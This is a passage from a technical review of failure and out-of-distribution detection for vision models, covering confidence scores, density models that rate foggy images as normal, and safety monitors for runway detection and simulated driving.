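In the failure-detection test, the new objects and the misclassified corrupted photographs both count as errors to reject. MSP scores best at 80.8%, while the nearest-neighbour score is barely better than chance at 51.9%. MSP also scores best when the known objects are clean photographs, sketches or other renditions.

This seems odd for clean photographs, where maximum logit is slightly better than MSP at detecting new objects but worse at detecting failures, although new objects count as failures. Yang and colleagues explain it by splitting the known images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

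AUROC(known vs new) = a × AUROC(correct vs new) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified vs new)

| Method | Correct vs new | Misclassified vs new | Correct vs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 54.7 | 86.4 |
| Maximum logit | 86.3 | 61.8 | 77.7 |
| Energy | 85.4 | 62.4 | 76.2 |

With a classifier that is about 76% accurate, maximum logit gains 1.7 points over MSP on misclassified images and loses 0.5 points on correctly classified ones. Its whole advantage comes from rating the misclassified images as more normal than MSP does. That helps in a test that only measures detection of new objects, but a monitor meant to catch errors should reject those images as well.

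The formulas for the scores may explain why this happens. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image the logits 10, 9.9 and 0, and another the logits 6, 0 and 0. The first image is nearly a tie between two classes, so its MSP is about 0.52. The second has one clear top class and an MSP above 0.99. Maximum logit and energy still score the second image as more likely to be out-of-distribution, because its logits are smaller. Fog that shrinks every logit without changing the top class would produce logits like the second image's, so maximum logit and energy would tend to raise a false alarm.

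Although MSP does better than the other detectors, at the threshold in the table it still discards more than half of the corrupted photographs that the classifier labels correctly, so an operator could not rely on it alone in bad weather.

### Rejecting what the deployed model gets wrong

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) define the task as detecting inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The two older rules for covariate shift were to reject every altered image or to accept every one. Under the new definition, the first rule is right only if the classifier fails on all altered images, and the second only if it fails on none.

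Papers still differ on whether a detector should flag changes in lighting or image quality. *COOkeD* (2025) counts them as normal, while *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) aims to detect them. Averly and Chao's results show that neither assumption holds in general. A standard ResNet-50 classifies 36.2% of ImageNet-R images correctly, compared with 60.6% for a version trained with CLIP on a broader range of images.

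An MSP threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images also accepted 71.6% of ImageNet-R images for the standard network and 92.3% for the CLIP network. Since the standard network classifies only 36.2% of ImageNet-R images correctly, at least 35% of all ImageNet-R images must be errors that the monitor accepted. For the CLIP network, the minimum is about 32%. The CLIP network is right far more often, but its rate of accepted errors could be almost as high because the monitor rejects so few images.

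Averly and Chao recommend setting the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified images instead of 95% of all normal images. This makes the monitor stricter, and most of the additional normal images it rejects are ones the classifier misclassifies. With this threshold, all five scores they tested detected new objects better, and MSP improved the most.

MSP was generally the best of the five scores at separating right from wrong answers on both ordinary and altered images, but no score was consistently best on new objects. Networks that were more accurate on altered images usually also had errors that were easier to detect. A ResNet-50 trained with more augmentation and softened labels was an exception. It was more accurate than many of the other networks, but its errors on ordinary images were harder to detect, perhaps because such training makes a network overconfident. The altered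 images were renditions, sketches, newly collected photographs and deliberately difficult ones, so the study did not directly test fog or sensor noise.

### Replications and objections

Later studies mostly agree that confidence scores are best at finding a classifier's own mistakes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers. Scores based on class probabilities were best at detecting misclassified images on both types of network. For new content, the best scores varied with the network and the content's distance from the training data. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured error detection on CIFAR-10 and found an AUROC of 92.3% for MSP and 82.2% for a simple feature distance. Adding the distance to a combination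 of MSP and entropy lowered the AUROC from 92.4% to 88.1%. Neither study tested corrupted images, and Gogulapati trained only one network.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that new objects are hard to detect because a classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes, and these may not distinguish a new object from a known one. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from these classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs.

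Real OOD detectors cannot train on new images in advance. Even a simple classifier trained on the features of both known and new images could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, and its error stayed above 5% with the largest DINOv2 network. Training the network to be uncertain on example outliers usually improved detection of new classes, but it lowered accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10%, which makes it a poor choice for a camera that has to work in rain.

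Wang and colleagues view the newer scores more favourably. They agree that maximum logit adds almost nothing on new classes, with 80.3% compared with 80.2% for MSP on the easier half of their ImageNet test. But they consider covariate shift worth detecting in its own right, for example when a car's perception system that learned to recognise other cars only by day has to work at night. By that standard, energy's stronger reaction to corrupted and restyled images is an advantage, and they recommend scores that depend on the size of the features. Such scores make sense for warning that conditions have changed, but the results on correctly classified photographs suggest that the warning shouldn't automatically stop the car.

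*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes evaluating monitors with two scores, each with its own threshold: one for unfamiliar inputs, such as energy, and one for likely mistakes, such as MSP. However, if a prediction has to pass both thresholds, adding MSP can catch more errors but can't remove the false alarms that energy raises in fog.

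## Why fog can make an image look more normal

Some OOD detectors model the training images directly instead of using a classifier. They learn a density p(x), which should be high for images like the training images, and flag any image for which it is low. They need no labels or examples of fog, but many of them rate foggy photographs as more normal than clear ones, and the error grows as the fog thickens.

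### How a density model scores an image

A common density model is the normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns an image x into a list of numbers u = f(x) of the same length. Training adjusts f so that the training images' values of u follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The log-likelihood of an image is then

log p(x) = log p_U(u) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is high when u lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x.

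A model can assign very high density to a small region that contains no training images, so an unusual image can get a low suspicion score, −log p(x). The score seems sensible because the density over all possible images must add up to one. Raising it at the training images therefore leaves less in total for other images, though not necessarily less for each one.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that Glow, a widely used flow, can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained it on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured −log₂ p(x) per pixel value, where lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and SVHN's house numbers 2.39, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 pixel values. Images of a single colour were the most likely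 of all, at 0.59 bits.

### Fog on CIFAR-10-C

In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) tested density models on CIFAR-10-C, which is the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C but has 19 corruptions instead of 15. They want a detector to flag every corrupted image, even if a classifier still labels it correctly. Their flow, CovariateFlow, splits an image into a smooth part and the remaining fine detail, then models the density of the detail given the smooth part.

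They score each image in three ways:

- Likelihood, where low values are suspicious.
- The length of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the pixels, where high values are suspicious. They call this typicality.
- Normalized score distance (NSD), which measures how many standard deviations the likelihood and the gradient each lie from their usual values, in either direction, and adds the two.

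The table gives CovariateFlow's AUROC in per cent at the mildest and strongest severities.

| Corruption | Likelihood | Gradient | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38.0 → 7.3 | 59.1 → 81.5 | 51.2 → 82.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 42.1 → 4.4 | 56.1 → 89.5 | 50.1 → 89.4 |
| Reduced contrast | 31.2 → 0.5 | 63.3 → 91.1 | 55.3 → 95.9 |
| Brightness | 57.0 → 78.6 | 46.1 → 32.2 | 50.6 → 68.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 100 → 100 | 7.0 → 0.1 | 99.5 → 99.8 |
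| Average of all 19 corruptions and five severities | 58.3 | 45.5 | 74.9 |

In the strongest fog, a foggy photograph gets a lower likelihood than a clear one in only about 7% of random pairs. A likelihood threshold chosen in clear weather would therefore probably raise fewer alarms in thick fog than on a clear day. The gradient score ranks fog correctly but fails on noise, which likelihood detects perfectly.

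Both fog results come from CovariateFlow, so the rise in AUROC from 7% to 82% is due to the change of score from likelihood to NSD. Comparing CovariateFlow with Glow shows the effect of the model more clearly. In the strongest fog, Glow has an AUROC of 22.1% with likelihood and 54.2% with NSD. CovariateFlow is worse than Glow with likelihood but much better with NSD, because NSD also counts an unusually high likelihood as a sign that an image is out-of-distribution.

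The likelihood problem is even worse on 64-pixel ImageNet photographs, where CovariateFlow's AUROC for fog falls from 6.1% to 0.3%. With NSD, the AUROC rises from 78.0% to 89.5%.

### Why losing contrast raises the likelihood

Koschmieder's law is a standard equation for the light that reaches a camera through fog:

I = tJ + (1 − t)A

J is the pixel's value in clear weather, A is the colour of the fog, and t is the share of the scene's light that gets through. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses this equation to add fog to simulated driving scenes, with t = exp(−βd) for an object at distance d. It defines visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. When visibility is 50 metres, β is 0.06 per metre, so an object loses half its contrast at about 12 metres. When visibility is 165 metres, an object loses half its contrast at about 39 metres.

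Fog therefore shrinks the differences between pixels by the factor t and moves every pixel towards A. As a simplified model of how these two effects compete, suppose that each pixel value follows a Gaussian distribution, independently of the others. Let z be the pixel's distance from the mean in standard deviations, and let a be the same measure for the fog colour A. The pixel's log-density is a constant minus z²/2, so z²/2 is a penalty for being unusual. Fog changes z to tz + (1 − t)a.

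The table applies this to pairs of pixels on either side of the mean, with t = 0.5.

| Clear pixels (z) | Fog colour (a) | Foggy pixels (z) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 0 | −1 and 1 | 2 → 0.5 |
| −2 and 2 | 2 | 0 and 2 | 2 → 1 |
| −2 and 2 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 2 → 2.5 |
| −1 and 1 | 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 → 0.625 |

If the fog colour equals the mean, the penalty falls from 2 to 0.5 and the image looks more normal. If the fog colour is four standard deviations above the mean, the average penalty rises to 2.5 and a likelihood detector detects the fog. For the first pair of pixels, the two effects cancel and the penalty stays the same when the fog colour is about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. In thinner fog, with t = 0.9, this happens at 8.7 standard deviations.

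Fog can't be four standard deviations from the mean in ordinary photographs. The pixel variances that Nalisnick and colleagues give for CIFAR-10 imply a standard deviation of about a quarter of the range from black to white, so white is only about two standard deviations above a mid-grey mean. In the simplified model, white fog of this thickness makes high-contrast pixels look more normal and low-contrast pixels slightly less normal. Fog could be four standard deviations from the mean only if the training images varied much less, such as footage from a uniformly dark place.

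Real density models also use the relations between neighbouring pixels, which makes fog harder to detect. If two neighbouring points are equally far away, the difference between them in fog is t(J₁ − J₂), and the fog colour cancels out. For a model of fine detail, fog of any colour therefore amounts to shrinking the detail towards its average, which is about zero. This probably explains why CovariateFlow does worse than Glow when scored by likelihood. The equation fits the fog in CIFAR-10-C only roughly, because that fog consists of random cloud patterns that do not depend on distance.

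An experiment on real photographs supports the explanation. When Nalisnick and colleagues moved the pixels of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images towards the mid-grey value of 128, the likelihood of both sets rose. This change is the fog equation with A = 128 and the same t everywhere.

A more accurate density model would not necessarily help. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an equation for the average gap in log-likelihood between normal images P and other images Q under a model p:

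E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how badly the model fits each set of images, and the entropy H measures how varied the set is. Likelihood ranks the two sets correctly, on average, only if the gap is positive. Halving the contrast everywhere lowers H(Q) by one bit per pixel value. Even if the model fits clear images perfectly, the gap is then negative unless the model fits the foggy images badly enough to offset this drop in entropy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports an experiment in which making a Gaussian density model less accurate steadily improved its detection.

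### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

One remedy is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, justify this with a property of standard Gaussian distributions in many dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples from a d-dimensional Gaussian lie about √d away from it. A sample near the centre is therefore very unusual despite its high density. Similarly, a flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a high likelihood but never generates images that look like them.

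One test averages −log p(x) over a batch of images and flags the batch if that average is too far above or below the training average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, and wrongly flagged about 1% of normal batches.

The test should catch thick fog and strong blur, whose likelihoods are too high, as well as noise, whose likelihood is too low. Thin fog is harder to detect because its effect is lost among the differences in contrast and texture between real photographs. Images vary far less in the simplified Gaussian model, where the average penalty over 3,072 pixels is 0.5 for a normal image, with a standard deviation of only 0.013. Fog with t = 0.95 and a colour equal to the mean would lower the penalty to 0.45, which is easy to detect. Larger batches help if the images are independent, but consecutive frames from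 a car are not, because they show almost the same scene.

Fog raises an image's likelihood and sensor noise lowers it, so the two effects could also cancel out. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that the usual remedies all rely on one or a few numbers calculated from the likelihood. A detector that uses so few numbers might treat an image with both faults as normal.

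### Separating fine detail and combining scores

Viviers and colleagues also trained a flow similar to CovariateFlow on whole images, and it reached an average AUROC of 67.8% with NSD. Training it on the fine detail alone lowered the average to 65.5%. CovariateFlow, which also uses the smooth part of the image to predict the detail, reached 74.9%. The gain therefore comes from modelling how detail depends on the smooth part. Fog and blur disturb this relation by leaving too little detail for the shapes in the image.

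The simplified Gaussian model doesn't explain why the gradient score detects fog. Its gradient has length |z|/σ, where σ is the standard deviation, so fog of average colour would shorten it. A real flow probably assigns high density to a narrower range of values in smooth regions, so the density changes more steeply there.

NSD still fails to detect some corruptions reliably. In the mildest fog, its AUROC is 51.2%, close to guessing. On the ImageNet photographs, its AUROC is only 42.2% for Gaussian noise at severity 2, so noisy images usually score as more normal than clean ones.

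A diffusion model detected fog better than an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE). Viviers and colleagues added noise to each image, rebuilt it with the diffusion model, and measured how much the result differed from the original. AUROC reached 95.0% in the strongest fog but stayed near 50% for reduced contrast at every severity. The VAE's AUROC, also based partly on reconstruction, fell from 31.9% to 4.2% as the fog thickened, so driving monitors that rely on reconstruction error may miss fog.

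### Correcting for simplicity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that likelihood closely follows how well an image compresses. Across their datasets, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. They therefore subtract the compressed size L(x), in bits per pixel value, from the usual score:

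S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Simplicity alone no longer makes an image look normal. With Glow, AUROC rose from 8.3% to 95.0% for images of house numbers and from 2.4% to 100% for images of a constant colour.

The correction is weaker on fog. Viviers and colleagues tested VAE-FRL, a VAE that uses the correction. Its AUROC rose from 51.5% in the mildest fog to 64.0% in the strongest. It scored higher on strong Gaussian blur (78.9%) and strongly reduced contrast (96.2%). But it averaged only 10.9% on Gaussian noise, because the noise increases the compressed size by more than it lowers the likelihood. With this correction, an operator would detect fog somewhat better but lose most of the ability to detect a noisy sensor.

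Kim and Yoon instead make unfamiliar images more complex by adding noise to each test image before scoring it. They add more noise when the image's features in a pretrained network are less similar to those of the training images. This restored the expected order of scores on standard datasets, but it worked about as well when they discarded the image and scored only the noise. The detection therefore comes from the similarity measure, and the method would flag a foggy image only if the fog changed that network's features enough.

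### Darkness

Dimming an image multiplies every pixel by the same factor, which is the fog equation with black as the fog colour. In the simplified model, black is about as far below the CIFAR-10 mean as white is above it, so dimming has the same mixed effect as white fog. Real night images also contain more sensor noise, which lowers the likelihood. CIFAR-10-C has no darkening corruption, so its results don't show which effect is stronger.

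Whether fog makes an image look more normal to a VAE depends partly on the distribution the VAE uses for pixel values. In *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021) tested images of a single shade and found the highest likelihoods near black and near white, so very dark images could pass as normal. High-contrast images had higher likelihoods than low-contrast ones with one pixel distribution, and lower likelihoods with another. Because fog lowers contrast, it could lower the likelihood in one VAE and raise it in another.

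They correct the bias towards black and white by subtracting the log-likelihood the image would get if the VAE rebuilt it perfectly. They correct for contrast by stretching every training and test image, subtracting its 5th-percentile pixel value and dividing by the gap between its 5th and 95th percentiles. If t and A are the same across the image, this removes both, so a foggy or dimmed image becomes identical to the stretched clear one, apart from rounding and clipping.

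Stretching an image's contrast suits an operator who wants alarms only for new objects, but it removes the warning for one who wants to know about fog or darkness. Outdoors it would work only partly, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones and stretching a dark image also amplifies its noise. It also can't restore detail lost to blur.

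## Runway detection from an aircraft with blurred, foggy and noisy images

A density model can rate a foggy photograph as more normal than a clear one. A much simpler check on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges avoids this mistake because it flags values that are too low as well as too high. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues tested such a check on a system that detects runways during landing. In heavy fog, the check rejected nearly every image, although the system was right on most of them. With one kind of blur, the check missed most of the system's errors.

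### The runway model and its images

The model is YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector that draws a box around each runway it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Dario and colleagues discard boxes with a confidence below 0.695. For each remaining box, they divide the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover, and accept the box as correct if the result is at least 0.7, where the usual requirement is 0.5. An image counts as wrong if the model misses the runway or draws a box that doesn't match the true one closely enough, so some of the errors are boxes in roughly the right place.

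The images come from *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset of landing approaches. Most are synthetic and were made with Google Earth Studio, which renders views of the ground from satellite images. The dataset's main task covers only clear daylight without clouds or precipitation. Dario and colleagues trained the model on 6,410 of these synthetic images, showing 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

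### How the three monitors decide

The monitors work in series, and any of them can reject an image. The first two run before the model and the third runs after it.

The position monitor is a fixed rule that checks whether the aircraft is inside the system's landing cone, which runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) before the aiming point on the runway. The aircraft must be on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, within 4 degrees of the centreline, and within set limits for pitch, roll and yaw. The cone is part of the operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers intend the system to work. The domain also excludes fog and rain, but the position monitor can't check for them because LARD has no weather records.

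The input monitor adapts a design that Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built for a drone that looks for people on a landing pad. Their version computes four numbers from each image, all between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey values spread. It is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, divided by its maximum of 8.
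- The edge measure is the share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours, according to a standard edge filter.

Dario and colleagues' version rejects an image if any one of the four numbers is extreme compared with the training images.

The logit monitor is a box-abstraction monitor. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) introduced the method for classifiers, and *BAM* (2024) applied it to object detection. To build one, engineers run the network on its training images and keep the internal values from correct predictions. They group similar sets of values into clusters, then record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in each cluster. These limits define a box with one dimension per neuron. At run time, the monitor rejects a prediction if its values lie outside every box for the predicted class.

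For example, suppose three correct detections produce the pairs (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 4). The box runs from 1 to 3 in the first value and from 4 to 5 in the second. The monitor rejects (2, 6) but accepts (3, 5), although no training example had that pair. Henzinger and colleagues warn that a point inside a box may still belong to the wrong class. Smaller clusters make the boxes tighter, while enlarging the boxes reduces false alarms. The check took less than a millisecond per image in their tests.

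In the runway system, the monitor's boxes contain the logits of correctly detected runways. The monitor therefore checks the bounding boxes that the model draws, and it has nothing to check when the model draws none.

### Results on uncorrupted images

Without a monitor, the model is wrong on 20.2% of the uncorrupted test images. The first three columns of figures are safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, as percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from them, gives the share of rejected images that the model got wrong.

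| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct images rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Logit | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

The model is wrong on 20.2% of the images. Together, the three monitors catch almost half of these errors (9.7 percentage points), but they also reject 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would catch 8.2 points. The model is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that pass all three monitors.

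Only the logit monitor clearly does better than chance at picking out images that the runway detector gets wrong. The detector is barely more likely to be wrong on images that the position or input monitor rejects than on the average image.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But monitors whose alarms are unrelated would also have a combined gain close to that sum. If each monitor caught its share of the errors independently of the others, the three together would catch about 10.2 points, slightly more than they do.

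The position rule might be more useful if the aircraft strayed further from its normal path. In flight tests by Torens and colleagues, removing images outside similar limits raised the share of correct detections from 74% to 96%, and the share of people found from 51% to 87%. Their flights included altitudes well above the limit and a camera tilted by 45 degrees. LARD's positions are scattered around the centre of the landing cone, so many of those outside the cone are probably close to its edge. The successor dataset, *LARD 2.0* (2026), tightens the cone and adds airports with several runways.

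The input monitor's false alarms probably have a different cause. Dario and colleagues give an example cut-off of 1% at both ends of each of the four ranges. If the fitted distributions were accurate, this cut-off would reject at most about 8% of the training images. The monitor rejects 19.1% of the test images. The 22 training runways are probably too few to represent the normal variation in terrain and light at the 79 new ones, so more varied training images could reduce these false alarms.

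### Results on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then applied five corruptions from ImageNet-C to the 2,212 test images, each at three severities, producing 15 versions of the set. They tested only the input and logit monitors, because corrupting an image doesn't change the aircraft's recorded position. Each figure is a percentage of the images in its condition.

| Corruption | Severity | Model errors | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct images rejected | Logit monitor: errors caught | Logit monitor: correct images rejected |
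|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mild | 28.1 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| | Medium | 45.1 | 44.6 | 53.7 | 12.8 | 9.0 |
| | Heavy | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Defocus blur | Mild | 24.6 | 7.3 | 26.7 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| | Medium | 42.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| | Heavy | 61.6 | 61.6 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Fog | Mild | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| | Medium | 26.1 | 19.9 | 58.7 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
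| | Heavy | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur | Mild | 27.2 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| | Medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| | Heavy | 40.7 | 28.4 | 43.3 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| Gaussian noise | Mild | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| | Medium | 60.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 3.7 | 14.6 |
| | Heavy | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The input monitor's apparent success in many of these conditions can be misleading, because a monitor can catch most errors by rejecting most images. In the heaviest fog, the model is wrong on 29.3% of images, and the monitor catches nearly all of these errors (28.1% of images). However, it also rejects the 66.6% of images that the model got right, which leaves only about one foggy image in 20 for the system to use. Rejecting the same number of images at random would catch errors on 27.7% of images.

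In five of the 15 conditions, the input monitor rejects every image. It therefore catches every error, but this is not evidence that it can tell good predictions from bad ones. It detects the corruption, so the safety gain depends on how often the model fails under that corruption.

The model's error rate and the input monitor's rejection rate diverge most clearly in fog. From the uncorrupted images to the heaviest fog, the error rate rises by 9.1 points, while the share of images the monitor rejects rises from 19.1% to 94.7%. The model still handles most foggy images correctly, but the monitor does not measure the model's performance.

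Medium frosted blur causes the opposite problem. The model's error rate nearly doubles, to 38.6%, but the input monitor rejects only 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as without corruption. It misses 32.7 of the 38.6 percentage points of error, and adding the logit monitor reduces this only to 27.5.

### Why image statistics detect fog and noise but not every blur

Fog pulls all the pixels towards one colour, which changes the average brightness, weakens the colours, narrows the spread of grey values and softens edges. The detector raises an alarm if any one of the four measurements leaves its normal range, so fog can trigger it in several ways.

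Noise affects the edge measure most directly, because it makes neighbouring pixels differ even on a blank surface. With pixel values from 0 to 255, noise with a standard deviation of only 10 would make more than a quarter of the pixels on a plain grey surface count as edges under the cut-off that Torens and colleagues use. That probably explains why even mild noise makes the input monitor reject 99.8% of the images.

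When Torens and colleagues blurred a drone's images by putting three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens, brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same as on normal flights. Only the edge measure separated the blurred images, where its highest value was 0.01, from those of normal flights, where its lowest was 0.1. Strong defocus blur has a similar effect, and the input monitor detects it reliably.

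The standard algorithm for frosted blur swaps nearby pixels and applies a light blur before and after. Swapping pixels distorts the outline of a runway but leaves average brightness, average saturation and entropy unchanged, because none of these depends on where the pixels are. It also creates small jagged differences between neighbouring pixels, which may offset the edges lost to the blur. A monitor could detect the distortion only with a measurement that takes account of shape.

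### Why the logit monitor fails under noise

Under the heaviest noise, the model gets 81.6% of images wrong. The logit monitor rejects only 6% of these (4.7% of all images) but 46% of the images the model gets right, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

Dario and colleagues attribute the monitor's weakness to its dependence on the model, because a corruption that disturbs the model also disturbs the values the monitor uses. This explains why the monitor's alarms become less reliable, but not why it would reject images the model gets right so much more often than images it gets wrong.

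A likely explanation is that noise lowers the model's confidence enough to make it miss the runway. If no box reaches the required confidence of 0.695, there are no logits to compare with the training examples, so the monitor has nothing to reject, but the image still counts as an error. When the model does find the runway, the noise still shifts its logits, so the monitor often rejects a correct box. Heavy defocus blur shows the same pattern to a lesser degree.

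If this explanation is right, raising an alarm whenever the model finds no runway would catch many of the missed errors. By definition, every image inside the system's operating domain shows one complete runway, so within that domain the alarm would never reject an image the model had handled correctly.

These errors may also be less dangerous than they appear from the figures. A landing system that receives no runway position can hand over to the pilot, but one that receives a misplaced box could steer the aircraft off course. Dario and colleagues count either error as one wrong image, although the metrics proposed by Guerin and colleagues can, in their general form, weight errors by how hazardous they are.

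The logit monitor is more useful when the model still finds a runway but places it badly. In the heaviest fog, the model is wrong on 47% of the images the monitor rejects, compared with 29.3% of all images. The monitor still misses nearly three quarters of the errors.

### Earlier tests of similar monitors

Some of the same researchers had already found monitors of these types unreliable. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets, which included new classes, noise, severe camera faults, changes in appearance and deliberate attacks. One monitor rebuilt the input image and checked the reconstruction error, the second used boxes around the values of a hidden layer, and the third, ODIN, used an adjusted version of the classifier's confidence.

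The table shows how well each monitor separated normal images from images with the strongest fog or snow, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for perfect decisions, 0 for random ones and −1 for decisions that are always wrong.

| Images | Reconstruction | Boxes | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
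| Traffic signs, fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Traffic signs, snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate overall than a random one, and found no statistically significant difference between the three. Reconstruction worked well in some conditions, but a good result on snow did not predict its performance in fog. On CIFAR-10, the box monitor scored zero because it flagged every image, with or without fog.

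Adding a monitor also lowered the score on ordinary traffic signs, from 0.96 for the classifier alone to between 0.50 and 0.64, mainly because of false alarms. The study used a small, old type of network, so a better one might have given better results. It also used only normal data to choose all settings, as engineers usually must.

The monitors in that benchmark were poor at detecting the corruptions. Guérin and colleagues tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help. For 27 sets of OOD images and two networks, they used the known labels to simulate a detector that rejects every OOD image and accepts every normal one. Even when the OOD images showed new classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also makes mistakes on normal images. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were altered versions of known classes, and it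 also rejected many correct predictions.

In a test with equal numbers of uncorrupted and heavily fogged runway images, a perfect fog detector would reject all the foggy images and no others. It would catch 59% of the model's errors, but the model would have been correct on about 71% of the images it rejected. The input monitor already behaves much like this in heavy fog, so making it better at recognising fog would hardly help.

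Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed with the task. The box monitor caught the largest share of model errors but did not stand out at catching OOD images. When they built its boxes only from training images that the network classified correctly, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. Dario and colleagues built the runway model's boxes the same way.

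### Whether false alarms matter if bad images are rare

Dario and colleagues consider the input monitor's high rejection rate acceptable because such corruptions are relatively rare in practice. The system's purpose partly supports this view, since its designers never intended it for fog. Ducoffe and colleagues note that aircraft already have automatic landing systems for bad weather, although these are expensive and reduce the number of landings an airport can handle. If a vision system rejects foggy images, the crew may be able to use an automatic landing system instead.

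Rare conditions also have little effect on the average. If 2% of images had the heaviest fog and the rest were uncorrupted, the input monitor's availability cost would rise only from 15% to 16%.

However, the argument is weaker for mild changes, which are presumably more common. The mildest brightness change raises the model's error rate by about 8 points, but the input monitor rejects 81% of the images. Bad images also come in groups. A camera in fog will probably produce foggy images for much of an approach, so even if the system is rarely unavailable on average, it could be unavailable for nearly all of some landings.

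Rarity doesn't justify the false alarms on uncorrupted images either. With all three monitors, the system loses 31.1% of its images to false alarms in the clear conditions it was built for. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use, and the test on uncorrupted images is enough to justify that conclusion. The conclusion is consistent with their defence of the input monitor, which concerns only corrupted images.

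It is harder to tell from separate images how much availability a landing system needs. An aircraft may be able to ignore a few rejected frames if the others give a consistent runway position, but a long run of rejections could force the pilot to take over. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends testing a monitor within the complete system. Researchers can run the same scenario with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

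## Simulated driving through nightfall, rain, fog and snow

In a driving simulator, the model steers a virtual car, so researchers can compare the detector's alarms with the car's crashes. Tests on separate images, such as the runway photographs, count every wrong answer as one error, whether or not it would have caused an accident.

Simulated driving is useful because a single frame rarely has a clearly wrong steering angle. Small steering errors may cancel out over the next few frames or add up until the car leaves the road. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) therefore count only collisions and drives off the road as failures. Their monitor, SelfOracle, is designed to predict these failures from the camera image a few seconds ahead. Later researchers have built on it and used it as a baseline.

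### How SelfOracle works

SelfOracle doesn't use the driving model. It measures how familiar the camera image is, in four steps:

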